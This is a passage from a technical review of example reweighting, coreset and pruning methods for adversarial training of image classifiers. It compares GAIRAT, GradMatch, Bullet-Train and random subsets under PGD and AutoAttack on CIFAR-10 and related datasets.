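Every image starts with a weight of 1. At each iteration, the algorithm samples a batch according to the weights, attacks only those images and trains on the results. It then scores each adversarial example x′ by comparing the most likely wrong class with the correct class y:

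$$w = \max_{k\neq y}\,\ln p_k(x') - \ln p_y(x')$$

The image's new weight is the average of this score and its old weight. Images outside the batch keep their old weights. Each batch has the same number of images from every class, with no repeats.

Case-aware training is closer to selecting by loss than by uncertainty, although Fan and colleagues justify its score by uncertainty sampling, an active-learning technique that picks the examples with the least certain predictions. The network's prediction is least certain when the wrong class and the correct one have equal probabilities, which gives a score of zero. If the wrong class has 90% and the correct one 5%, the network is confidently wrong and the score is 2.9. Swapping the two probabilities gives a score of −2.9, and a negative weight can't be a sampling probability. The code must convert the weights, but the paper doesn't explain how.

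The experiments used a ResNet-18 and measured how long training took to reach a given accuracy. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and 10 restarts.

| Dataset | Accuracy reached | Ordinary adversarial training | Case-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60% robust | 179.2 s | 167.7 s |
| MNIST | 90% robust | 1,075.2 s | 941.8 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% robust | 0.85 h | 0.67 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 55% robust | 2.09 h | 1.33 h |
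| CIFAR-10 | 60% robust | 7.50 h | 2.37 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% clean | 11.87 h | 4.66 h |

Case-aware training was about three times as fast at reaching 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only 12% faster at reaching 90% on MNIST.

The paper has no separate random-subset control, but ordinary training is close to one because it picks its batches at random. Its MNIST times are all multiples of 12.8 seconds, and the case-aware times are all multiples of 12.9 seconds, allowing for rounding. These are presumably the lengths of one iteration. If so, the paper compares weighted and random selection with about the same number of images attacked per iteration, and case-aware training needed fewer iterations (73 instead of 84 to reach 90%). Case-aware training also used equal class sizes, and Fan and colleagues didn't test the effect of this separately.

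The results give little evidence about the robustness of a fully trained network. The CIFAR-10 graphs cover 3,000 iterations, which is fewer than eight passes through the training set at the default batch size of 128. The paper reports no repeated runs, no AutoAttack results and no value for the perturbation budget. The budget was probably below 8/255, because a score of 60% would be very high for a ResNet-18 at that budget. The ResNet-18 that Li and colleagues trained at 8/255 scored about 52% under PGD.

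### Counting the steps to the boundary

The most influential method in this group, GAIRAT, keeps every image but gives some of them almost no weight. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one that introduced TRADES, proposed it in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*. They argued that adversarial training strains a network's capacity because the network has to classify each image and everything within the budget around it. Networks that could easily fit all the clean CIFAR-10 images still made errors on attacked training images after 100 epochs. They concluded that the limited capacity should go to images near the decision boundary, which are the easiest to attack.

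They didn't use the loss to find these images, because adversarial training teaches the network to prevent high-loss adversarial examples. The remaining differences in loss are then a poor guide to importance. Instead, they counted the PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify the image. If κ is this count and K is the maximum number of steps, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

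The constant λ sets how many steps an image must withstand before its weight drops. With λ = 0 and K = 10, as in the main experiment, the weights are as follows.

| Steps withstood (κ) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

An image that withstands all ten attack steps gets a weight about 22,000 times smaller than one that the network misclassifies before any attack. This is close to dropping the image, but it saves no time because the algorithm still has to attack it. The algorithm rescales the weights to average 1 in each batch. It applies them only in the second half of training, because distances to the boundary mean little until the network has learned something.

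Zhang and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a larger network than ResNet-18, five times with each method on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 0.031 (just under 8/255), GAIRAT raised median accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.92% to 85.75%. The standard deviation was about half a point, so chance doesn't explain the gain. Under a stronger version of PGD with 40 steps and five restarts, GAIRAT raised accuracy from 51.28% to 55.61%.

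### The re-evaluations

A few months later, Hitaj and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, reduced GAIRAT's accuracy from 55% to 44% with a small change to PGD. They multiplied the network's class scores by a constant before computing the loss. This changes the gradient that PGD follows but leaves every prediction the same, because the highest score stays the highest.

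Hitaj and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack, but Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) did in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, which introduces their method, LRAT. They also used a version of the CW (Carlini and Wagner) attack that runs PGD with a different loss, one that compares the highest score among the wrong classes with the correct class's score. The table gives their results, in percent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

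| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.88 | 51.16 | 49.74 | 48.57 |
| GAIRAT | 80.97 | 56.29 | 45.77 | 32.57 |
| LRAT | 82.80 | 53.01 | 50.49 | 48.60 |

GAIRAT is five points ahead under PGD but 16 points behind under AutoAttack. The paper's results for plain GAIRAT on a larger network are less reliable because the CW and AutoAttack entries have identical means and standard deviations, probably through a copying error. But Gao and colleagues also combined the same weighting with TRADES on that network, and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 52.14% to 37.82%.

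### Higher PGD accuracy without more robustness

No attack finds every adversarial example, so accuracy under an attack is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = \text{true robust accuracy} + \text{share of images where the attack missed an adversarial example}$$

A training method can raise accuracy under PGD either by making more images robust or by causing PGD to miss more adversarial examples. AutoAttack accuracy is an upper limit on the share of images that are robust, so the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is the minimum share that PGD missed. This gap was 2.6% of the test images for ordinary adversarial training and 23.7% for GAIRAT. GAIRAT's reweighting lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 16.0 points and widened the gap by 21.1 points, which together give its 5.1-point gain under PGD.

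Hitaj and colleagues explain the misses as gradient masking. A linear classifier suggests how this could happen, because each wrong class counts in its gradient in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose the network gives the correct class 30%, two rivals 25% and 20%, and the other seven classes 25% in total. The strongest rival has only 36% of the weight in the gradient, so the attack uses much of its limited budget moving towards classes that are unlikely to win. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the ratios between the probabilities to the tenth power, which gives the strongest rival 90% of the weight. CW avoids the problem by using only the scores of the correct class and its strongest rival.

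GAIRAT may produce such flat probabilities because it gives almost no weight to images that withstand PGD. Once an image barely withstands the attack, training does little to make the network more confident about it. Gao and colleagues report that about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had weights below 0.2.

The step count can be misleading when the attack fails. An image can withstand ten steps because it is far from the boundary or because PGD got stuck, and GAIRAT reduces its weight in both cases. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of an image that withstood all 50 steps of PGD, whose loss had nearly stopped rising by step 14. A version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size fooled the network at about step 15. GAIRAT would have treated this image as one of the safest. Ordinary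 adversarial training might also fail to find the adversarial example, but it would still train on the image at full weight.

Wang and colleagues also object that the count can take only a few values, so images with the maximum count include both safe and vulnerable ones. They replace it with a margin, the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class, which varies continuously and doesn't depend on the path of the attack. Case-aware training compares the same two probabilities, but on a logarithmic scale. Wang and colleagues report that weighting by this margin beat GAIRAT and other methods. However, the margin will be misleading if the network's probabilities are.

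Gao and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that an image's vulnerability depends on the attack. In their experiments, the 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD weren't the same as the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW, so weights based on PGD would neglect images that CW can exploit. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GAIRAT's accuracy under CW dropped in the same way when they trained it with CW instead of PGD.

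Their own method, LRAT, trains on both attacks and sets a minimum for the total weight of each image and its attacked versions. This removed the damage under AutoAttack but also nearly all of the benefit. LRAT's lead over ordinary adversarial training was 0.03 points, or three of the 10,000 test images, even though it runs two attacks on every training image. The researchers acknowledge that the improvement is minor.

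### The reply from GAIRAT's developers

In the published version of the GAIRAT paper, Zhang and colleagues concede that the method "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks". They don't cite the report by Hitaj and colleagues. In the appendix, they report that CW reduced the accuracy of both GAIRAT and ordinary adversarial training to around 40%, and they attribute this to the mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing. They argue that training against one attack can't be expected to stop all others. But the ordinary adversarially trained network that Gao and colleagues tested was also trained only on PGD, and it kept 48.57% accuracy under AutoAttack.

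Zhang and colleagues report an AutoAttack result of 59.64% for a version called GAIR-RST, slightly above the 59.53% of the method it builds on. Both methods used 500,000 additional training images, so neither figure is comparable with those in the table above. Zhang and colleagues also released the GAIR-RST network on their code page and invited others to attack it.

The result doesn't support giving safe images less weight, because GAIR-RST doesn't do that. Its loss for each image is w times a penalty for a PGD example plus 1 − w times a penalty for a CW example. Every image therefore has a total weight of 1, and the step count only determines which attack the network trains on more.

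The 0.11-point lead is also smaller than the likely effect of a difference in budgets. The code page lists GAIR-RST's budget as 0.031, or 7.9/255, and the older method's as 8/255. The TRADES network that Li and colleagues tested lost about 17 points under PGD as the budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255. At that rate, a difference of 0.1/255 would account for about 0.4 points, though the rate may differ for these networks.

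Interest in images near the boundary has continued. The 2025 method by Ghosh, Xu and Zhang looks for them through clusters of latent features.

### Accuracy-crucial and robustness-crucial examples

By 2023, researchers had proposed several ways of treating examples unequally, and some contradicted each other. For example, a method called MART emphasises misclassified images, while another, called FAT, weakens the attack on images that are easy to fool. In an attempt to reconcile them, Ge, Li and colleagues, in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, asked what different examples contribute. They gave each training image a "robustness confidence", a running average of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class after an attack:

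$$c^{t} = \alpha\,c^{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,p_y(x')$$

Here t is the epoch and α controls how slowly the average changes. Ge and colleagues called the images with the lowest values accuracy-crucial and those with the highest values robustness-crucial. In their experiments, each group contained 30% of the images. The robustness-crucial images show clear, typical objects, while the accuracy-crucial ones are often hard even for people to recognise.

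The TRADES loss has separate terms for accuracy and robustness, so the researchers could change the weight of one term for one group at a time. They did this from epoch 50 of 100, with these results on CIFAR-10:

- Raising the accuracy weight on accuracy-crucial images improved clean accuracy, but robust accuracy then declined as training continued. The same change on robustness-crucial images had little effect.
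- Lowering the robustness weight gained more clean accuracy for less lost robustness when applied to accuracy-crucial images.
- Raising the robustness weight gained more robustness for less lost clean accuracy when applied to robustness-crucial images.

Raising the robustness weight had less effect for robustness-crucial images than for accuracy-crucial ones. To get effects of similar size, Ge and colleagues raised the weight from 6 to 18 for the robustness-crucial images, but only from 6 to 8 for the accuracy-crucial ones.

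Their method therefore ranks all images by robustness confidence and steadily increases the robustness weight from the least confident to the most. This is nearly the reverse of GAIRAT, which gives the most weight to images that attacks fool quickly, and it is consistent with the argument for dropping hard examples. The clean-accuracy term still applies to every image, so the network can learn to recognise the hard ones without having to classify them correctly under attack.

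With TRADES, this improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. GAIRAT's history is a reason to be cautious about such a result. Ge and colleagues used AutoAttack only on methods that train with a one-step attack. In those methods, they varied the attack step size between images instead of the robustness weight. The table gives their results in percent, averaged over three runs. FastAT is FGSM training with a random starting point, and GradAlign adds a penalty to keep the gradients consistent around each image.

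| Dataset | Method | Clean, original | Clean, adapted | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FastAT | 76.13 | 89.22 | 38.94 | 37.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | GradAlign | 75.96 | 76.50 | 38.41 | 40.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | FastAT | 48.47 | 61.29 | 16.93 | 16.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | GradAlign | 48.65 | 49.78 | 17.03 | 17.38 |
| TinyImageNet | FastAT | 34.72 | 61.03 | 9.64 | 11.92 |
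| TinyImageNet | GradAlign | 35.54 | 53.36 | 11.28 | 12.61 |

CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are harder datasets with more classes. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in four of the six comparisons, by up to 2.3 points, and clean accuracy rose in all six. The change also prevented the sudden collapse in robustness that affects one-step training, with almost no extra computation. But even the best CIFAR-10 result, 40.58%, is well below what multi-step training achieves with a ResNet-18.

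These gains may not come from the ranking. The original methods used one fixed step size for every image, so the adapted versions could also differ in average step size. Weaker attacks in training tend to raise clean accuracy whichever images receive them. The equivalent of a random-subset control would keep the same set of step sizes but assign them to images at random. Shuffling GAIRAT's weights among the images in each batch would test it in the same way.

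## Choosing a subset that matches the full training gradient

Scoring each image separately, whether by loss or by closeness to the decision boundary, ignores overlap. Twenty nearly identical photographs can all score highly, even though the network would learn almost as much from one of them. Coreset methods avoid this by choosing images as a group. They select a small weighted subset that would change the network's parameters in nearly the same way as the full dataset, train on it for several epochs, then select again. In adversarial training, this has cut training time to between a third and a half of the time needed with the full dataset. But robust accuracy fell in every published AutoAttack comparison covered here, and the only evidence that a gradient-matching coreset beats a random subset comes from tests using PGD attacks.

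### The matching objective

An attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Training follows the gradient with respect to the network's parameters θ, and this is the gradient that a coreset has to match. If gᵢ is the gradient for the attacked version of image i, the objective is

$$\min_{S,\,\gamma}\;\Big\lVert \sum_{i\in V} g_i-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\, g_j\Big\rVert,\qquad g_i=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x'_i,y_i)$$

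V is the full training set, S the subset and γⱼ the weight of image j.

Suppose a network has two parameters and four training images, A, B, C and D, with gradients (4, 0), (4, 1), (0, 3) and (−1, 3). The gradients add up to (7, 7). Keeping A and C with a weight of 2 each gives (8, 6), which is a distance of 1.4 from the full sum. Keeping A and B with the same weights gives (16, 2), which is 10.3 away, because neither gradient is close to those of C and D. A method that scored each image separately by gradient length would choose A and B, since their gradients are the longest.

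Finding the best subset is intractable for large datasets, so practical methods approximate it. One of them, CRAIG, minimises the total distance from each image's gradient to the nearest selected gradient, and weights each selected image by the number of images it represents. This is the k-medoids objective, so CRAIG is a clustering method. It groups examples by their effect on training, which is close to the aim of adversarial structural clustering. In the toy example, it would keep either A or B, and either C or D.

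GradMatch reduces the error directly by repeatedly adding the image whose gradient best matches the remaining error and refitting all the weights. Here it would choose B and D, and weights of 2.15 and 1.62 would reproduce (7, 7) exactly. An exact match is possible only because the gradients in this example have two dimensions, so two gradients in different directions can reach any point. A ResNet-18's gradients have about 11 million dimensions, one per parameter, so some error is practically unavoidable.

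### Adversarial coreset selection

Both algorithms were designed for ordinary training. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, adapted them to adversarial training by attacking the images before computing the gradients. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train on the full dataset for a while (the warm start).
2. Attack every image and compute its gradient, using only the network's last layer to save time.
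3. Select a subset and its weights.
4. Run adversarial training on the subset, typically for 20 epochs, then return to step 2.

The warm start gives the network reasonable parameters before the first selection. Judging by the pseudocode and the reported times, it adds little to the total computation. With a 30-epoch warm start and a 50% subset, the algorithm trains on the full data for 15 epochs, then skips to epoch 30. The remaining 70 epochs use half the data, so the total is equivalent to 15 + 35 = 50 epochs on the full data instead of 100. The 15 warm-start epochs, almost a third of that total, involve no selection.

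Another shortcut brings the method closer to random selection. The method splits the data into small groups, apparently of 20 images each, and chooses among these groups instead of single images. If the groups are random, their average gradients vary about √20 ≈ 4.5 times less than the gradients of single images, so the algorithm has smaller differences on which to base its choice.

An extended version of the paper, *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022), gives a theoretical reason for matching gradients. For a convex loss and a suitable step size,

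$$\min_{t<T} L(\theta_t)-L(\theta^*)\;\le\;\frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{\Delta}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Gamma_t$$

L(θ) is the total adversarial loss on the full dataset, and θ* is the best possible parameters. T is the number of steps, Δ limits how far the parameters can be from θ*, and σ limits how steep the loss is. Γₜ is the gradient error at step t. Longer training shrinks the first term, but the second remains as long as the subset's gradient differs from the full gradient. The bound assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so it is only a motivation for matching the gradient. It holds for any way of choosing the subset, including at random.

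Dolatabadi and colleagues cut TRADES training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 344 to 179 minutes by using half the data. Robust accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255 fell from 44.19% to 41.52% with GradMatch. When they used plain PGD training instead of TRADES, it rose from 41.39% to 45.23%.

That rise may have little to do with which images GradMatch chose. The extended paper also reports results for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for the normal number of epochs and for half as many. The table gives accuracies in percent.

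| Training data | Epochs | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Normal | 86.25 | 45.49 | 2,713 |
| CRAIG, 50% | Normal | 83.57 | 41.78 | 1,365 |
| GradMatch, 50% | Normal | 83.47 | 42.16 | 1,364 |
| Full | Half | 86.79 | 48.86 | 1,024 |
| CRAIG, 50% | Half | 83.18 | 48.90 | 517 |
| GradMatch, 50% | Half | 84.28 | 48.98 | 523 |

Halving the epochs on the full data raised robust accuracy by more than three points, which suggests that the longer run had overfitted. The shorter run also beat both normal-length coreset runs on clean accuracy, robust accuracy and time. It took less than half as long as the longer run, so the hardware may have differed, but even half the longer run's time would be 1,357 minutes. A coreset also reduces the amount of training, so it could improve on an overfitted baseline regardless of which images it contains.

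Dolatabadi and colleagues emphasise the last three rows, where the coresets matched the full data's robust accuracy in about half the time but lost 2.5 to 3.6 points of clean accuracy. This is a better result for coresets. The obvious next comparison would be full-data training for a quarter of the epochs.

They also varied how often they selected a new subset in the half-length runs. Selecting every epoch instead of every ten raised robust accuracy by about one point and training time by 11%.

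Dolatabadi and colleagues also tried adding the unselected images to CRAIG's subset without attacking them. Clean accuracy rose from 80.36% to 84.43%, but robust accuracy fell from 45.07% to 39.83%. This result is relevant to the clustering studies, which also trained on selected adversarial examples together with clean images.

The paper's AutoAttack results cover only perceptual adversarial training, which limits the attack by a learned measure of visual similarity instead of by pixel changes. With 40% of CIFAR-10, GradMatch scored 34.11% at 8/255, compared with 37.96% for the full data. With half of a 12-class subset of ImageNet, it scored 60.64% at 4/255, compared with 68.89% for the full data. The main table shows a loss of just 0.06 points on the ImageNet subset because it averages over five attacks, and a large gain against one that distorts the image's geometry almost cancelled the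 loss under AutoAttack.

In the comparison with random selection, which used TRADES, GradMatch had a lower robust error at every subset size tested. This is the best direct evidence for matching gradients, but the paper gives the results only as a graph, without AutoAttack figures. It also doesn't state whether the random runs had the same warm start, or whether the random subset changed every 20 epochs as the coreset did. A difference in either could account for some of GradMatch's lead.

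### Training on 30% of CIFAR-10

*Less is More* claims in its abstract that pruned training is much faster and gives "similar or superior robust (and clean) accuracy". Li and colleagues' AutoAttack results don't support this. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, selected a new subset every 20 epochs, and used 30% of CIFAR-10 or 50% of CIFAR-100.

One of their two methods, Adv-GRAD-MATCH, uses the gradient-matching objective. The other, Adv-GLISTER, sets aside 10% of the training images and looks for the subset that would give a network the lowest loss on attacked versions of those held-out images. The table shows the results with TRADES; accuracies are in percent. It includes Bullet-Train, an earlier method that keeps all the images but attacks some of them with fewer steps.

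| Dataset | Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Full data | 82.73 | 49.06 | 1× |
| CIFAR-10 | Bullet-Train | 84.60 | 47.93 | 2.16× |
| CIFAR-10 | Adv-GLISTER | 77.62 | 41.61 | 3.45× |
| CIFAR-10 | Adv-GRAD-MATCH | 75.67 | 42.19 | 3.01× |
| CIFAR-100 | Full data | 55.85 | 23.39 | 1× |
| CIFAR-100 | Bullet-Train | 59.43 | 23.85 | 2.23× |
| CIFAR-100 | Adv-GLISTER | 51.26 | 20.57 | 1.91× |
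| CIFAR-100 | Adv-GRAD-MATCH | 51.03 | 20.42 | 1.88× |

On CIFAR-10, the two pruning methods lost about seven points of robust accuracy and five to seven points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Bullet-Train was faster than both and had higher clean and robust accuracy. Pruning also lowered AutoAttack accuracy in all four tests with MART, by 1.4 to 7.1 points. Pruning did better than the full data only under PGD, with MART on CIFAR-100 and with TRADES on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255 after 200 epochs. The body of the paper acknowledges that both clean and robust accuracy fell.

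Li and colleagues also combined pruning with Bullet-Train. When they pruned with Adv-GLISTER, the combination raised the speed-up on CIFAR-10 to 5.66 times, with 40.77% accuracy under AutoAttack. Someone willing to accept 41.61% might reasonably accept this lower accuracy for the extra speed.

They tested other subset sizes under PGD at 8/255, again on CIFAR-10 and for 100 epochs. The accuracies are in percent.

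| Share of data | TRADES, Adv-GLISTER | TRADES, Adv-GRAD-MATCH | MART, Adv-GLISTER | MART, Adv-GRAD-MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.36 | 35.88 | 30.31 | 39.39 |
| 30% | 46.06 | 45.76 | 46.25 | 47.07 |
| 50% | 48.18 | 47.85 | 48.11 | 50.61 |
| 70% | 49.36 | 49.17 | 47.15 | 51.98 |
| 100% | 51.83 | 51.83 | 52.59 | 52.59 |

Most of the loss occurs when the subset is smaller than 30% of the data, so they chose that size. But TRADES still lost about 2.5 points when trained on 70% of the data. If a large part of CIFAR-10 were redundant for robustness and the methods could find it, dropping 30% should cause almost no loss.

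Longer training recovered some of the lost accuracy. With 200 epochs, Adv-GRAD-MATCH reached 43.63% under AutoAttack, while full-data training fell to 47.53%, probably because of overfitting. This narrowed the gap from about seven points to four, but doubling the epochs removes much of the time saved by pruning. The 200-epoch pruned run would be only about 1.4 times as fast as the 100-epoch run on the full data, which scored 49.06%.

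None of these experiments includes a random subset, even though Li and colleagues cite a study in which random selection beat pruning by loss.

### Fewer attack steps instead of fewer images

Bullet-Train saves time on the attack itself. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *BulletTrain*, divide the images in each batch into three groups:

- Outliers, which the network misclassifies even without an attack, get no attack steps.
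- Boundary examples, which it classifies correctly until they are attacked, get all ten steps.
- Robust examples, which it classifies correctly even under attack, get two steps or fewer.

Telling the last two groups apart would normally require running the attack that the method is meant to avoid. Hua and colleagues instead rank the correctly classified images by the variance of the network's class probabilities on the clean image, which is high when the network is confident in one class. They treat the images with the highest variance as robust, and how many they include depends on the network's recent robust accuracy.

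With TRADES on CIFAR-10, on average 28% of the images were boundary examples, 54% were robust and 18% were outliers. The attacks take 0.28 × 10 + 0.54 × 2 ≈ 3.9 steps per image. Adding one pass for the update gives 4.9 passes instead of 11, a reduction by a factor of about 2.3. The measured speed-up was a factor of 2.2.

An experiment on MNIST tested the reasoning more directly. Ordinary PGD training reached 90.6% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3. Without attacks on the boundary examples, no setting exceeded 40%. Leaving out the attacks on outliers did not lower robust accuracy, while leaving out those on robust examples lowered it by 1.4 points at the best setting.

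Hua and colleagues reported almost no loss of robustness for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 56.61% to 56.35%, and networks trained with and without the method were practically equal under 100-step PGD with ten restarts. They also tested giving every image the same smaller number of steps, which works much like a random control. Four steps per image gave the same speed-up of 2.2 but only 53.95% accuracy, so the method's allocation of steps helped, at least against PGD.

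The AutoAttack results from Li and colleagues are less favourable but still good for TRADES, which lost 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 with Bullet-Train. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy was about 2.8 points with or without Bullet-Train, so there is no sign of the gradient masking that inflated GAIRAT's results. MART lost 3.2 points on CIFAR-10, and its gap widened from 5.7 to 6.9 points.

### Random pruning against pruning by loss

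The study Li and colleagues cite, *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), trained networks with one-step FGSM from a random starting point. Early in training, it permanently discarded part of the dataset, either at random or by loss. The loss-based version removed equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss images, on the view that the former are often mislabelled and the latter redundant.

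The table gives averages over 30 runs, in percent, with standard deviations for AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Share removed | Clean, random | Clean, by loss | AutoAttack, random | AutoAttack, by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 73.26 | 70.71 | 39.63 ± 0.62 | 37.84 ± 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 64.04 | 50.64 | 33.54 ± 1.30 | 25.32 ± 1.43 |
| MNIST | 20% | 97.78 | 94.10 | 60.77 ± 11 | 67.43 ± 9.80 |
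| MNIST | 60% | 98.01 | 94.60 | 65.50 ± 0.013 | 70.11 ± 7.81 |

Training on the full datasets gave 44.59% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 70.05% on MNIST. With 60% of CIFAR-10 removed, random selection led by 8.2 points. The standard error of that difference is about 0.35 points, so chance can't explain it. Random selection was also slightly faster because it doesn't compute and sort losses.

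On MNIST, pruning by loss did better under AutoAttack, but Li and colleagues leave this result out when they cite the study. The MNIST results vary widely between runs, and the standard deviation of 0.013 next to values of 7 to 11 looks like a misprint. Kaufmann and colleagues also highlight that pruning 60% by loss beat the full dataset, but the difference is 0.06 points, with a standard error of about two.

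In further tests on CIFAR-10, removing only low-loss images was by far the most harmful, while removing only high-loss images was slightly worse than random pruning. The low-loss images therefore weren't redundant. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) goes further by keeping only easy examples, and reports that this works better than existing coreset methods.

### Why a random subset is hard to beat

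A random subset already gives an unbiased estimate of the full gradient. If k of n images are drawn at random, each has a k/n chance of selection, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{n}{k}\sum_{j\in S} g_j\Big]=\frac{n}{k}\sum_{i\in V}\frac{k}{n}\,g_i=\sum_{i\in V} g_i$$

In the toy example, there are six ways to keep two of the four images. With weights of n/k = 2, the pairs' gradients sum to (16, 2), (8, 6), (6, 6), (8, 8), (6, 8) and (−2, 12), which average to the target, (7, 7). Four of the six pairs are as close to the target as CRAIG's choice. The other two are far off, but such unbalanced draws become very unlikely in large samples.

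Dividing by n gives the average gradient per image. The typical error of a random subset's average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)}$$

where σ now measures how much the gradients of single images vary around their average. For 15,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, this is 0.007σ. A batch of 128 images has an error of about 0.088σ, nearly 13 times as large. Even a perfect coreset could remove only the smaller error from each update.

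Selecting images by loss biases the gradient estimate, because their gradients differ systematically from the rest. Random error shrinks as the subset grows, but the bias may not shrink much until the subset includes almost all the data. Coreset weights are meant to correct for this bias, which may be why gradient matching does better than pruning by loss.

The argument is limited because errors in individual batches largely cancel out over an epoch, while the subset's error persists until the next selection. The estimate is also unbiased only for parameters that don't depend on the subset. After 20 epochs on the same images, the network has partly fitted them, and their gradients no longer represent those of the images left out. A coreset has the same problem, since its gradients match the full training gradient only at the parameters used for the selection.

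Drawing a new random subset every epoch would largely solve this. But 100 epochs, each on a new random 30% of the data, use each image about 30 times, almost the same as 30 epochs of ordinary training. A shorter run on the full data, with the learning-rate schedule shortened to match, is therefore a natural control for any pruning method. Li and colleagues don't report a 30-epoch TRADES run for their CIFAR-10 experiments, which would be about 3.3 times as fast as the full-length run, between the speeds of their two pruning methods.

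## Clustering unlabelled images in a network's feature space

Few of the selection methods so far have beaten a random subset under AutoAttack, and most were never compared with one this way. The best result for clustering comes from a slightly different problem, choosing extra images to add to a training set. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) used k-means to pick a fifth of a large pool of unlabelled images. The resulting network reached 57.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 54.2% for a random fifth of the pool. That lead is probably real, but the claim of saving training time is much weaker, because training on the whole pool for the same number of epochs worked almost as well.

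### Extra images with guessed labels

Adversarial training needs more images than ordinary training to generalise well. Labelling images is expensive, so researchers often add unlabelled ones, an approach called semi-supervised adversarial training. An ordinary network, the intermediate model, first learns from the labelled images. It then labels the extra images, and adversarial training uses both sets. The training objective is

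$$\min_\theta\;\; \frac{\gamma}{|S_l|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_l} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,x,y)\;+\;\frac{1-\gamma}{|S_u|}\sum_{x\in S_u} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,x,\hat y(x))$$

Here S_l is the labelled set, S_u is the set of extra images, and ŷ(x) is the intermediate model's predicted label for x. L_adv is the loss after an attack, and γ sets the weight given to the labelled images.

Ghosh and colleagues added 500,000 photographs to CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. In separate runs, they added a million synthetic images from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They did the same for SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits with 73,000 labelled training images and 531,000 extra ones.

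Adding all 500,000 extra photographs raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.2% to 58.6%. But training took 28.5 hours instead of 10.7, and some methods use far larger pools, with 100 million or more generated images.

### Picking images between clusters

The method differs from adversarial structural clustering (ASC) in two ways. It clusters unaltered images before any attack, and it prefers images that lie between clusters, whereas ASC's centre-weighted rule prefers those near the centres. It selects only once, before adversarial training starts:

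1. Run every extra image through the intermediate model and record its latent features.
2. Group the features with k-means.
3. For each image, measure the distances d₁ and d₂ to the nearest and second-nearest cluster centres.
4. Keep the images with the smallest gap, d₂ − d₁.
5. Fill the rest of the subset with random images from the remainder of the pool.

The setting β is the share of the subset that comes from step 4. With a subset of 200,000 images and β = 0.4, the method picks 80,000 by their gap and 120,000 at random.

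As an example, suppose there are only two latent features, with one cluster centre at (0, 0) and another at (10, 0).

| Image | Features | d₁ | d₂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| B | (4, 0) | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| C | (4.8, 0) | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| D | (4, 12) | 12.6 | 13.4 | 0.8 |

If the method keeps two images, it takes C and D. C is a sensible choice because it is almost exactly halfway between the centres. D is more questionable. It is no closer to the halfway line than B is, but it has a smaller gap because it is far from both centres. In general, if the two centres are a distance s apart and the image is a distance h from the halfway surface, then

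$$d_2-d_1=\frac{2\,s\,h}{d_1+d_2}$$

The gap shrinks as d₁ + d₂ grows, so the method favours outliers as well as images between clusters. It also favours images between two centres that are close together, because s is then small.

### Two rival scores

Ghosh and colleagues also tested a Gaussian mixture in place of k-means. This model assumes the features are drawn from several bell-shaped distributions, each with its own centre and spread. It gives each image a probability of belonging to each distribution, and the method keeps the images whose two highest probabilities are closest to each other.

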